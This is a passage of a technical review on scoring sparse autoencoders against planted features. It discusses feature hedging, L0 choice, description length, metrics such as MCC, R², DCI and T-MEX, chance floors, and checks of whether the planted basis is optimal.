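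Uniqueness depends on the type and size of the SAE. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found only 30% agreement between two Llama 3 8B SAEs that had about 131,000 latents each and differed only in their random seed. Their test was stricter because it matched latents one to one and required the encoder weights to agree as well as the atoms. They also used TopK, which gave less agreement than an L1 penalty in their experiments. Wider SAEs agreed less. Longer training increased agreement, so some of the differences come from unfinished training rather than from equally good ways of dividing the data.

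Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE width gives a unique and complete dictionary of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a width to suit their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical features exist.

### Merging in narrow dictionaries

An SAE with fewer atoms than features must omit or merge some features. Merging two features loses nothing if they always occur together in the same proportions. In most other cases, a merged atom reconstructs the data imperfectly, but it can still give a lower error than an atom that matches one feature exactly.

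Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied this with an SAE that had a single latent. They planted two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, in 50 dimensions. The first, f₁, was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often f₂ was active along with it.

| f₂ active when f₁ is on | f₂ active when f₁ is off | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ |
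| 20% | 0% | f₁ plus some of f₂ |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some of f₂ with a weak L1 penalty, f₁ alone with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some of f₂ |

They call the mixing *feature hedging*. In the independent case, where the latent was correct, the decoder's offset contained f₂ at a strength of 0.2, its average over the data. In the last two rows, the SAE recovered both features when it had two latents. In the second row, where f₂ is a child of f₁, a second latent would cause absorption instead.

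The mixing comes from minimizing squared error, as it did for the first latent of a Matryoshka SAE. Suppose f₁ is active alone on 30% of inputs and together with f₂ on 10%, and the SAE has no offset or penalty. An atom equal to f₁ leaves 20% of the activations' squared length unexplained. The best single atom is tilted 17 degrees towards f₂ and leaves 14% unexplained. A stronger L1 penalty does not help here because f₂ never appears without f₁, so adding some of f₂ to the atom does not make the latent fire on more inputs.

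The nine coloured shapes are an equivalent decomposition, with no higher error than the full-size planted dictionary. Adding the activations of the three blue latents and dividing by 1.414 recovers the strength of "blue" exactly. The tilted atom is a lossy compromise with a higher error than the full-size planted dictionary. It reconstructs neither f₁ nor f₁ + f₂ correctly, though a wider dictionary could describe both without error.

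To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old atom contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the atom should lose that part and move along the new latent's direction. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along random directions as a baseline. On Gemma-2-2B, with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was much more common at 4,096 latents and below, but it never disappeared. The baseline may be too lenient. Trained atoms tend to point in directions where the data vary, and this alone could make them move along each other's directions more than along random ones.

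### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still merge features if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, the atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first. When the correlations were negative, that component was negative.

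A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. At 18, it still learned many correct atoms, but at 5, every atom was a mixture of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with a dictionary of the planted features limited to the same L0. The SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the planted dictionary had 4.88. They also prove that when L0 is below the true value, the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error.

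The planted basis is suboptimal at an L0 of 5, and raising L0 later does not fully correct the learned atoms. When L0 started at 2 and increased to 11 during training, many atoms remained wrong, even though the planted solution was available by then. Starting at 20 and decreasing to 11 worked.

One proposed way to find the right L0 without knowing the planted features is to compute the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. Mixed atoms overlap, so this average should be lowest at the true L0, as it was when tested. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results for detecting known concepts with a few latents.

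The method assumes that the features barely overlap. For the coloured shapes with fixed strengths, the average overlap between atoms is 0 for the six separate atoms and 0.25 for the nine pair atoms, so the method would favour the six even if the experimenter had planted the nine.

The true L0 also depends on the resolution. It is 2 for the six atoms and 1 for the nine. An SAE with nine latents and an L0 of 1 can describe the data perfectly, but one with six latents and an L0 of 1 cannot. The smaller SAE would lose half of the squared length if it kept the planted atoms, but only 17% if it learned three of the coloured shapes exactly and used each of its other three atoms for a pair of the remaining coloured shapes that share a colour or a shape. Both SAEs have an L0 below the planted value, but only the first finds an equivalent decomposition.

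### Description length

Reconstruction and sparsity do not say how many atoms to use, so some researchers have looked for a further criterion. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the data. They imagine sending the activations to someone as a message. For each input, the sender names the active latents and gives their values, which takes at most about

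L0 × (B + log₂D) bits

where D is the number of latents and B is the number of bits used for each value. Lowering L0 shortens the message, but it usually requires a larger D to keep the same error, and longer names for the latents. The sender also has to send the dictionary once, a cost that they ignore because it becomes small when spread over enough data.

An existing SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs 1,405 bits per input if B is 7. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation would take 5,376 bits. The reported figure for a dictionary with a separate atom for every possible text of 128 tokens is 13,993 bits, but this comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula does, gives about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest message, though by a smaller margin, and unlike the other two it loses some information. It is also hard to justify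 ignoring the bits needed to describe a dictionary that has more atoms than any data set could have texts.

They then trained SAEs of different widths on images of handwritten digits, keeping the reconstruction error the same. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. Sparser SAEs learned almost complete digits, and denser ones learned small dots. Most people would consider pen strokes sensible parts of a digit, but this result comes from one simple data set.

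Description length can also count against splitting. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, and the sender transmits the on/off state of every latent separately. If the features are independent, two latents take 0.938 bits per input, while separate latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" take 0.954. If the features occur together on 5% of inputs, the two latents still take 0.938 bits, but the three take 0.859. The three latents have the lower L0 in both cases, so selecting for sparsity would favor them each time.

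The main objection is that the answer depends on the code used to send the message. For the coloured shapes with fixed strengths, three reasonable codes give these lengths in bits:

| Code | Six atoms | Nine atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour and the shape, or name the pair | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Send the on/off state of each latent separately | 5.51 | 4.53 |
| Name each active latent from the full dictionary | 5.17 | 3.17 |

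If each of two codes determines the other, they contain the same information, and a sender who exploits all the dependencies between latents needs the same number of bits for both. The number of bits can differ only if the sender ignores some of those dependencies. Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore them because people need to understand each latent without checking all the others. Under that assumption, description length measures how concisely a dictionary describes the data for a human reader, which is useful but does not show which features the data contain.

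In Ayonrinde and colleagues' example of animals and birds, the description length depends on the code used to send the features. An SAE could learn "bird" and "other animal", which never occur together. If each is active on 10% of inputs, sending them separately takes 0.938 bits per input on average. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 0.922 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this saving as an advantage of hierarchical features, but it comes from the code, since a sender could use the same two-step message for "bird" and "other animal".

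*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a more complete version of the criterion to compare SAEs with models whose atoms switch on in blocks. This version also counts the bits needed to correct the reconstruction error and send the dictionary, which allows a fairer comparison between dictionaries with different errors or sizes. In the paper's experiments, the description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. The description length still depends on how the sender encodes the active blocks and their values.

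Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary does help distinguish the decompositions of the coloured shapes when the two strengths vary separately. The six-atom dictionary needs 3.17 bits per input to name the active atoms and 2B bits for their strengths. To match this with one active latent, an SAE would need roughly 2^B atoms for every coloured shape, one for each distinguishable ratio of the strengths. Naming one of these atoms takes about 3.17 + B bits and its strength takes another B, so the messages are equally long. But with B = 7, this dictionary has 1,152 atoms instead of six. With fixed strengths, the nine-atom dictionary has only three extra atoms, and the number of bits per input needed to describe them approaches zero as the data set grows.

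## What recovery scores report when several decompositions are correct

Suppose an experimenter plants three colours and three shapes, and the SAE returns nine coloured shapes. Its MCC is 0.707 even if both dictionaries describe the data perfectly, because the score compares the SAE's dictionary only with the planted one.

If a theorem determines the features only up to a class of changes G, a score that tests the method against the theorem should not depend on which member of the class the method returns:

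S(planted, g(learned)) = S(planted, learned) for every change g in G

The score should also fall when the method's answer lies outside the class of equivalent decompositions. Claims about real models also need to specify which representations count as equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that "language models represent concepts as directions" is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

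### What each score leaves unchanged

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning. MCC was the main score in 25 of them, R² in nine and DCI in two.

To compute R², one fits a regression, usually linear, that predicts each planted source from all the learned outputs together. R² is the share of the sources' variance that the regression explains. DCI disentanglement also starts by training a predictor for each source, and then records how important each output was for each prediction. Let pᵢ be the shares of output i's importance that go to the d sources. The output's score is

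Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log d

where H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the shares are spread. An output that matters for only one source scores 1, and an output that matters equally for all of them scores 0. With three sources and shares of 80%, 20% and 0%, the score is 0.54. The overall score is an average in which outputs with more total importance count for more.

| Change to the learned outputs | MCC on activations | R² (linear) | DCI disentanglement |
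|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Same | Same | Same |
| An invertible function of each output | Changes, unless computed on ranks | Changes | Same, with a flexible predictor |
| Any invertible linear map | Changes | Same | Changes |

A low MCC is therefore evidence against a method only if the theory guarantees that individual axes can be recovered, and an R² of 1 is no evidence that the method found them.

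### Two degrees of freedom in a circuit

Joshi and colleagues tested these scores without training any network. They drew the sources, usually five of them with 1,000 samples, and computed the "learned" outputs with a formula. Since they knew exactly how the outputs related to the sources, a misleading result had to come from the score. They want a score to have four properties:

- It depends on the encoder and not on how strongly the sources are correlated.
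- It is 1 if the outputs capture everything that can vary independently, and lower otherwise.
- It does not change when an encoder has extra outputs but identifies the sources equally well.
- It is close to 0 for outputs that have nothing to do with the sources.

None of the scores they tested has all four, and MCC has none of them.

Their example for the second property is a current flowing through a resistor. An experimenter might plant four quantities: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Two laws connect them:

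R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α is a constant of the material. With four quantities and two equations, only two can vary freely. An encoder that returns T and I has lost nothing, since the laws give R and V. As long as the current is not zero, any pair except T and R would do. Joshi and colleagues say that the right level of description depends on what the representation is for, and that one cannot work it out from the representation alone.

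MCC cannot distinguish a sufficient pair (T and I) from an insufficient one (T and R). It averages only over matches, so both pairs score 1.0, as does T alone. Dividing by the number of planted quantities instead would give both pairs 0.5, which would wrongly penalize T and I.

R² does better in this case. Suppose that R and I vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. A linear regression on T and I explains all the variance of T, R and I and 98% of the variance of V, for an average R² of 0.995. A regression on T and R explains none of the variance of I and 49% of the variance of V, for an average of 0.62.

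In the experiments, one of the ten sources was a function of two others. Dropping it lost no information, but every score changed as if an independent source had been dropped. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy, but R² can detect it if the regression is flexible enough and has enough data to predict the missing source perfectly. A linear regression can fail completely, because the product of two independent sources with mean zero is uncorrelated with both. When the dropped source was the cube of another, R² and DCI stayed close to 1.

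With ten independent sources, omitting any source loses information. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one source, while R² fell to about 0.1. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement also tends to 1 in this setting as the sample grows, because a missing source has no importance for any output and drops out of the weighted average. But their measured DCI scores fell as they removed sources.

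### Correlated sources

MCC can also rise or fall when the encoder stays the same. Take two sources with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let each output contain some of the other source:

z₁ = s₁ + εs₂ and z₂ = εs₁ + s₂, with ε between 0 and 1

The covariance of s₁ and z₁ is 1 + ερ, and the variance of z₁ is 1 + ε² + 2ερ. Their correlation is therefore

r = (1 + ερ)/√(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

By symmetry, s₂ and z₂ also have correlation r. The opposite matching, s₁ with z₂, has ε + ρ in the numerator, which is smaller than 1 + ερ by (1 − ε)(1 − ρ). The best matching therefore pairs s₁ with z₁, and the MCC is r. Although the outputs contain the same mixture for every ρ, the MCC changes with ρ. It is lowest at ρ = −ε, where it equals √(1 − ε²), and approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1.

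| Correlation of the sources | MCC, mixture with ε = 0.5 | MCC, 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, shows an exception to Joshi and colleagues' general claim that MCC approaches 1 for mixed outputs. After a 45-degree rotation, one output is proportional to the difference of the sources. When the sources are nearly equal, that difference is almost uncorrelated with either of them, so the MCC falls towards 0.5. Correlation between the sources can therefore raise or lower an encoder's score, depending on how the encoder mixes them. In the experiments, it raised the scores of randomly mixed encoders, which reached up to 0.97.

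An MCC of 0.99 accurately measures prediction, since each output is almost a copy of its source on those data, but it is not evidence that the encoder separates the sources. With synthetic data, researchers can test for separation by scoring the trained encoder, without retraining it, on new data in which the sources are independent. This test does not work for parent and child features, because a child feature cannot be active without its parent.

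DCI disentanglement has the opposite weakness. It was close to zero even for moderately mixed outputs, so a mixture that preserves all the information can score about as low as one that preserves none.

### More outputs than sources

An SAE usually has many more latents than a toy problem has sources, and extra outputs affect each score differently. Joshi and colleagues linearly mixed five sources into a growing number of outputs. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 outputs per source to about 0.80 with ten per source, although every output was still a mixture.

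MCC fell in a case where no output mixed sources. Each source had its own group of outputs, such as its sine and cosine, and the group determined the source exactly. MCC matches each source with a single output, so it was about 0.85 with two outputs per source and 0.65 with ten.

For larger groups, the construction divides a source's range into intervals and activates one output per interval, much as an SAE tiles a circle with latents. Suppose a source is uniform between 0 and 1, and each of ten outputs is 1 in a different tenth of the range and 0 elsewhere. The best single output has a correlation of only 0.52 with the source, but a linear regression on all ten explains 99% of the source's variance. A low MCC can therefore mean that the SAE has split a feature into many latents.

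### Scores that chance alone produces

Even random outputs correlate a little with the sources in a finite sample, and matching selects the largest of these accidental correlations. With n samples, each one has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m is then roughly

√(2 log m / n)

Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many outputs as samples. They advise against trusting MCC when the number of outputs exceeds a tenth of the number of samples, and recommend always reporting a random encoder's score as well.

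The figure of 0.83 is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives 0.48. The paper attributes the gap partly to heavy tails in small samples. But the predicted values in its table correspond to ten outputs, and therefore 20 samples. With 20 samples, the largest of ten accidental correlations averages only about 0.42, and the matched average cannot be higher. Scoring only a held-out fifth of the data, or four samples, would give a value above 0.8. This explanation is a guess, because the paper describes such a split for R² and DCI but not for MCC.

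The rule about m/n also does not follow from the formula, because m appears there only inside a logarithm. With 1,000 outputs and 2,000 samples, m/n is again 0.5, but the formula gives 0.08. Tests on synthetic data can use millions of samples, which makes the floor negligible for features that are active often enough.

The formula can underestimate chance correlations when features are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 5 of 1,000 inputs, and each of 3,200 random latents also fires on 5 inputs. The formula gives 0.13 for 3,200 outputs and 1,000 samples, but a latent that shares just one active input with the feature has a correlation of 0.20, and about 80 latents will do so by chance. There is a 47% chance that at least one latent shares two or more active inputs with the feature, in which case the best correlation is 0.40 or more.

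Scores on directions also have a floor, which depends on the number of dimensions instead of samples. With n = 100, the same formula gives 0.40 for the best cosine between a random vector and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the data of Korznikov and colleagues. The exact distribution of the cosine gives about 0.35, so an MMCS of 0.35 in that setting is no better than chance, though no random atom would realistically pass their threshold of 0.8. In 768 dimensions, the floor for 4,096 random atoms is about 0.13.

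In small toy models the floor can be very high. For 16 planted features in 8 dimensions, 16 random atoms should get an MCC on directions of about 0.6, and a larger dictionary should get more. Song and colleagues reported 0.63 for a standard SAE on a problem of this size, which is close to what an untrained dictionary would score and so is little evidence of even partial recovery. Their TopK result of 0.97 is far above the floor.

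### Cosines depend on the inner product

A cosine also depends on the inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any invertible linear map of the token vectors leaves a language model's predictions unchanged if the final activations change to match. The predictions therefore do not determine the inner product. In the earlier example of two models with identical predictions, such a map changed the cosine between two token vectors from 0 to −0.71.

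Park and colleagues proposed a way to choose in 2024. Their causal inner product is meant to place concepts at right angles if they can vary separately. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes it as the ordinary inner product after whitening. For two vectors u and v, with Σ the covariance matrix of the token vectors, this gives

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v

Whether an atom passes a threshold can depend on whether the score uses ordinary or whitened cosine. For example, if the planted direction is (1, 0) and the learned atom is (0.8, 0.6), their ordinary cosine is 0.80. If the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 1, with no covariance, their whitened cosine is 0.55. If the variances are swapped, it is 0.94.

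In a synthetic benchmark, the ordinary cosine is at least consistent with the SAE's loss, which measures error in the same coordinates. It can still hide a failure when planted directions are close together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that two features can have almost the same direction and remain separately readable, and that the direction which reads a feature can be nearly perpendicular to the one which represents it. Both happen with

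d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.995, 0.0995)

The cosine between d₁ and d₂ is 0.995. Taking the dot product with (1, −10) gives the first feature's coefficient exactly, because the product is 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₂, but the cosine between this reading direction and d₁ is only 0.10. An SAE with a single atom halfway between d₁ and d₂ would get an MMCS of 0.999 but couldn't tell the features apart. If the two coefficients are uncorrelated and have equal variance, whitening the activations makes d₁ and d₂ orthogonal, and the atom's cosine with each drops to 0.71. The same paper shows that the problem disappears if the vectors that represent and read features all have lengths close to 1.

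### Scores that allow for mixing

When the theory leaves a class of changes undetermined, one can search the class for the change that brings the learned answer closest to the planted one:

S_G = max over g in G of S(planted, g(learned))

Every member of the class then gets the same score. The choice of G matters, because a larger class can only raise the maximum.

R² with a linear regression does this for all linear maps, so it is 1 for the 45-degree rotation and any other invertible mixture. It is also 1 for the raw activations if there are no more features than dimensions and the planted directions are linearly independent, so a perfect R² is then no evidence that the SAE did anything useful. Superposition makes the test harder. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, the average R² from the raw activations is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features, or about 3% for 3,200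 features in 100 dimensions. An SAE that scores much higher on held-out data has extracted something that no linear map of the activations could provide.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the linear map can also use correlations between sources. In the paper's simulation, a well-trained encoder returned a function of only one hidden variable, Z₁. Its R² was 0.998 for Z₁, but also 0.75 for Z₂ and 0.80 for Z₃. The encoder hadn't recovered Z₂ or Z₃; their scores were high because Z₁ accounts for 9/12 of the variance of Z₂ and 16/20 of the variance of Z₃.

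A score for directions can compare the spaces that groups of atoms span. Let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors that span the planted space, and let the columns of Q be the same for the learned space. The singular values of PᵀQ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two spaces. If the planted plane contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the learned plane contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), the cosines are 1 and 0.8, so the angles are 0 and about 37 degrees. Rotating the axes within either plane doesn't change these angles.

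Principal angles don't depend on the axes chosen within each space or on which latents fire. They are also zero whenever both groups span the whole space, as in the LessWrong experiment with two pairs of features in a plane. Even random spaces overlap. The squared cosines of the angles between two random k-dimensional spaces in n dimensions average k/n, and any two planes in three dimensions share at least a line. Computing the angles also requires deciding which atoms belong together, and Bhalla and colleagues found cosine similarity unreliable for that.

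MCC after alignment applies the same idea to activations. In *ICE-BeeM*, Khemakhem and colleagues distinguish weak identifiability, up to a linear map, from strong identifiability, up to order, scale and a shift. They trained image models from 20 random starting points and compared the learned features between runs. To measure weak identifiability, they fitted a linear map on half of the test images and computed MCC on the other half. They fitted the map with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. To measure strong identifiability, they computed MCC without the map. By both measures, the features agreed more across runs when the models received class labels.

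Alignment should be scored on held-out data because a linear map can fit almost anything when there are more encoder outputs than samples. Even on held-out data, alignment hides any linear mixing, including mixing that the theory rules out. For example, independent subspace analysis allows rotations within a block but not between blocks. An unrestricted linear map would give a perfect score to an encoder that mixes two blocks, so the alignment should use a separate map for each block. Reporting MCC with and without alignment shows how much of a low score comes from linear mixing.

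### Testing which sources an output depends on

Yao and colleagues propose the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX, which does not measure correlation strength. It starts from a table of the dependencies between sources and outputs expected under the theory. An entry is 1 if the output should depend on the source and 0 if it should not. If a theorem leaves two sources mixed in one output, that output has two entries of 1.

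A statistical test then checks each entry. It asks whether the output is independent of the source once the values of all the other sources are known. Conditioning on the other sources removes the indirect predictions that inflate R². T-MEX is the number of entries where the test results differ from the table, so lower is better. If the theory holds, its expected value is at most

α × (number of 0 entries) + (1 − β) × (number of 1 entries)

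where α is the tests' false-positive rate and β is the probability that they detect a real dependence.

The simulation tested one output, which should depend only on Z₁, against three hidden variables. With α = 0.05 and perfect detection, the T-MEX score for such an output should average at most 0.1. The well-trained encoder averaged 0.12 over 50 data sets. When Yao and colleagues added small amounts of Z₂ and Z₃ to its output, T-MEX rose to 2, while R² for Z₁ was still 0.94. An encoder trained for only 51 steps had a T-MEX score of 1.18.

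They also used the output to correct for the influence of Z₁ when estimating the effect of one observed variable on another. The error in that estimate followed T-MEX closely and had no clear relation to R². A test on videos of ants gave similar results. Among classifiers that detected grooming with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 1 gave significantly worse estimates of a treatment's effect than those with a T-MEX of 0.

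T-MEX does not measure the size of a violation, so with enough data, a trace of the wrong source counts as much as an equal mixture. It also tests every pair of source and output. With 3,200 of each, that is more than ten million tests, and at α = 0.05 a perfect encoder would produce about half a million errors. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple testing, which makes weak dependences harder to detect.

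T-MEX fails on the circuit. Each of the four quantities is determined by the other three, so once those three are known, nothing can depend on the fourth. The tests should therefore find no dependence anywhere. Even for an encoder that returns T, R, I and V perfectly, they would miss all four of the 1s in the 16-entry table, just as they would for pure noise.

According to the formula of Joshi and colleagues, MCC for outputs that are linear mixtures of two causally related sources approaches 1 only as the correlation becomes perfect. Yao and colleagues, who also criticize MCC, overstate the case by saying it would be 1 for such outputs.

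### Graphs that fit the same observations

Causal discovery, which tries to infer from data which variables influence which, has a longer history of scoring answers that the data cannot tell apart. Suppose X is a standard Gaussian and

Y = 0.8X + e

where e is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.36. Both variables then have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Drawing Y first and setting X = 0.8Y + e gives exactly the same distribution. No number of observations can show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. With non-Gaussian noise, the direction can become identifiable, for much the same reason that ICA works.

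With more variables, independence alone can determine the direction of some arrows. In the chain X → Y → Z, X and Z are dependent but become independent once Y is known. The same is true of the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z. In X → Y ← Z, however, X and Z start out independent and generally become dependent once Y is known. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs imply the same independences if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected variables both pointing at a third. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent.

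A score that counts wrong arrows has the same problem as MCC. If the true graph is X → Y → Z, the reversed chain has two wrong arrows and X → Y ← Z has only one, so the graph that the data can rule out gets the better score.

Researchers therefore often compare equivalence classes. In a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, an edge has an arrow only if it points the same way in every graph in the class. The other edges are plain lines. Both chains have the CPDAG X — Y — Z, so the distance between their classes is zero. The graph X → Y ← Z keeps its arrows, and its distance from the true class is two.

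Equivalent graphs can imply different effects of interventions. The structural intervention distance, which Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann introduced, counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph is wrong about how changing the first variable affects the second. If the true graph is X → Y → Z, the distance out of six pairs is 0 for that graph, 3 for the fork and 6 for the reversed chain. For a whole equivalence class, one reports the lowest and highest values, here 0 and 6, because a single number would hide how little observations alone determine about the effects of interventions in this case.

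Yao and colleagues show that a causal graph learned from mixed outputs can match the true graph perfectly, so a graph score has to be reported with a score for the variables.

Scores for planted features can use ranges in the same way. For the circle planted as a cosine and a sine feature, the range would run from the lowest to the highest MMCS over all equivalent pairs of axes. If two SAEs score 0.75 and 0.98 against the planted pair only because their four atoms are rotated differently, both would get a range of 0.71 to 1.

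## What a planted basis can certify

Researchers score SAEs on planted features to learn how far to trust SAEs on language models, whose features nobody knows. Inferring this from a score takes several steps, and the score supports only one of them.

### From a high score to true features

The argument from a high score usually goes like this:

- The SAE's atoms match the planted features.
- The planted features are the only correct description of the synthetic data.
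- So the SAE finds the correct description when there is one.
- Language-model activations resemble the synthetic data in the ways that matter.
- So the SAE finds the true features of language models.

A score well above chance shows that the SAE's atoms match the planted features, but proving that those features are the only correct description requires a uniqueness theorem. Without uniqueness, a high score means that the SAE is biased toward the description the experimenter chose, as the Matryoshka design is on SynthSAEBench. That bias helps on a real model only if the model's own features are organised in the same way.

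The argument leaves out the loss, which determines whether the recovery would survive better optimisation. In the LessWrong experiment with independent amplitudes, a few runs found the planted features, while others with the same settings learned the diagonals and reached a lower loss. Someone who saw only the runs that found the planted features would have reported good recovery, but that result would have disappeared with a better optimiser.

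No test on planted data can show that real activations resemble the planted ones. Success on very sparse data is especially hard to generalize to real activations, because *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs generally fail to fully recover the planted features once those features become less sparse.

### From a low score to failure

People draw several different conclusions from a low score, and these need different assumptions.

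| Conclusion | Must the data determine the planted basis? | What must be true of the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| The SAE did not return the planted features | No | Nothing |
| The SAE describes the data wrongly | Yes | Nothing |
| Training missed a better solution | No | It is lower at the planted basis than at the learned one |
| The loss is unsuited to these data | Yes | It is lower at some wrong basis |

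When a planted child has a fixed strength and appears only with its parent, an SAE that absorbs the parent supports only the conclusion in the top row. When the amplitudes are independent and uniform, the diagonals are a wrong description, caused by the loss rather than by a failure in training.

### Checking the planted features before training

A benchmark author can sometimes rule out the planted basis as an optimum before training anything. Dorrell's condition on pairs of features depends only on their directions and coefficients, so one can check it on a sample from the generator. Independent features that are rarely active pass at any angle, because each covers its full range while the other is off. Strict parent-child pairs fail, and SynthSAEBench contains 10,752 pairs of a parent and its direct child.

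Under an L1 penalty, a low score on such a pair is therefore no evidence of bad training. Dorrell's analysis doesn't cover the other sparsity limits that most current SAEs use.

An SAE can also split a very frequent feature across two latents. For data that vary along a single direction, Dorrell shows that, with a small penalty, the best SAE uses one latent if the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise it uses two latents with opposite atoms, one for values above the median and one for values below. Suppose a planted feature is active on 60% of inputs with varying strength. The matching latent then has exactly the planted direction, but it fires on only 50 of every 60 inputs where the feature is active, which gives an F1 of 0.91.

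Passing the condition proves much less than failing it. The planted axes in the LessWrong experiment pass it, even though the diagonals have a lower L1.

### The oracle comparison

A more direct test is to compare the loss of an oracle dictionary with that of the trained SAE, using the same number of atoms, the same penalty or L0 limit, and the same held-out data for both. The oracle's latent activations can come from a slow search for the best code on each input, which tests whether the planted directions are good atoms. They can also come from an ordinary encoder trained while the atoms stay fixed, which tests whether an SAE could use them.

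If the oracle has the higher loss even with the best codes, the planted basis is suboptimal, as it was when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 too low. If the oracle has the lower loss with the best codes but not with a trained encoder, the one-step encoder is probably the obstacle. If it has the lower loss with a trained encoder too, the SAE could have reached that loss but did not in training.

One can also start training at the planted atoms. If the atoms drift away while the loss falls, the planted basis is not a local minimum. If they stay, another basis may still have a lower loss.

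Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a failure that this comparison could help explain. The generator plants 256 features in 64 dimensions, with up to eight active on average. The experiment tested when ReLU SAEs recover the features and when they merge a parent with its child, but in 200 runs they did neither. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, yet the cosine between a typical planted feature and its best atom was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.35 for random atoms. Doubling the training time in the best setting raised the typical cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729, and another 3,300 runs with a faster training method also produced neither full recovery nor merging.

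In one setting, all the features were independent. The data then determine the planted directions, so the SAEs had not found an equivalent decomposition. It is harder to tell whether the loss favoured the planted directions. In the setting with the best cosines, about six features are active at an average strength of 1.5, so the planted codes have an average L1 of 9.1. With no reconstruction error and a penalty coefficient of 0.003, their loss is 0.027. If a trained SAE has a higher loss, a better combination of atoms and codes exists, but a one-step encoder might be unable to produce those codes. Plascencia leaves comparisons with exact codes to later work.

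The trained SAEs' encoders probably did not return the codes with the lowest L1, even for their own atoms. The SAEs used between 75 and 123 latents per input on average, but in 64 dimensions, any activation built from non-negative amounts of more than 64 atoms can also be built from 64 or fewer of them with no higher L1. The excess L1 may be small, since Plascencia counts a latent as active at any value above 10⁻⁸.

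Plascencia also warns against applying theorems about the best dictionary to trained SAEs. For two nested features and ideal codes, the best dictionary provably merges the parent with the child, but none of these SAEs merged them. The paper leaves open whether the difference comes from the encoder, the larger number of features, the finite sample or the path of training.

### A second generator

The oracle comparison can't show that the planted basis is undetermined. An author can check for this by trying to write a second generator that produces the same data from different planted features.

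Take the parent p and the child c, perpendicular and each with strength 1. Suppose that the parent is active on half of all inputs and the child on 40% of those. The activations are then zero on 50% of inputs, p on 30% and p + c on 20%. A second generator plants p and a = (p + c)/√2 instead. It activates p alone on 30% of inputs, a alone with strength 1.414 on 20%, and nothing on the rest. The two generators produce exactly the same data, but they give opposite verdicts on the same SAE:

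| Atoms the SAE returns | Scores if p and c are planted | Scores if p and a are planted |
|---|---|---|
| p and c | MCC 1, F1 1 | MCC 0.85, F1 0.88 |
| p and a | MCC 0.85, F1 0.88 | MCC 1, F1 1 |

MCC here compares directions, and F1 is the average over the two latents, matched one to one. No pair of atoms has an MCC above 0.96 on both generators. The best compromise pairs p with an atom halfway between c and a.

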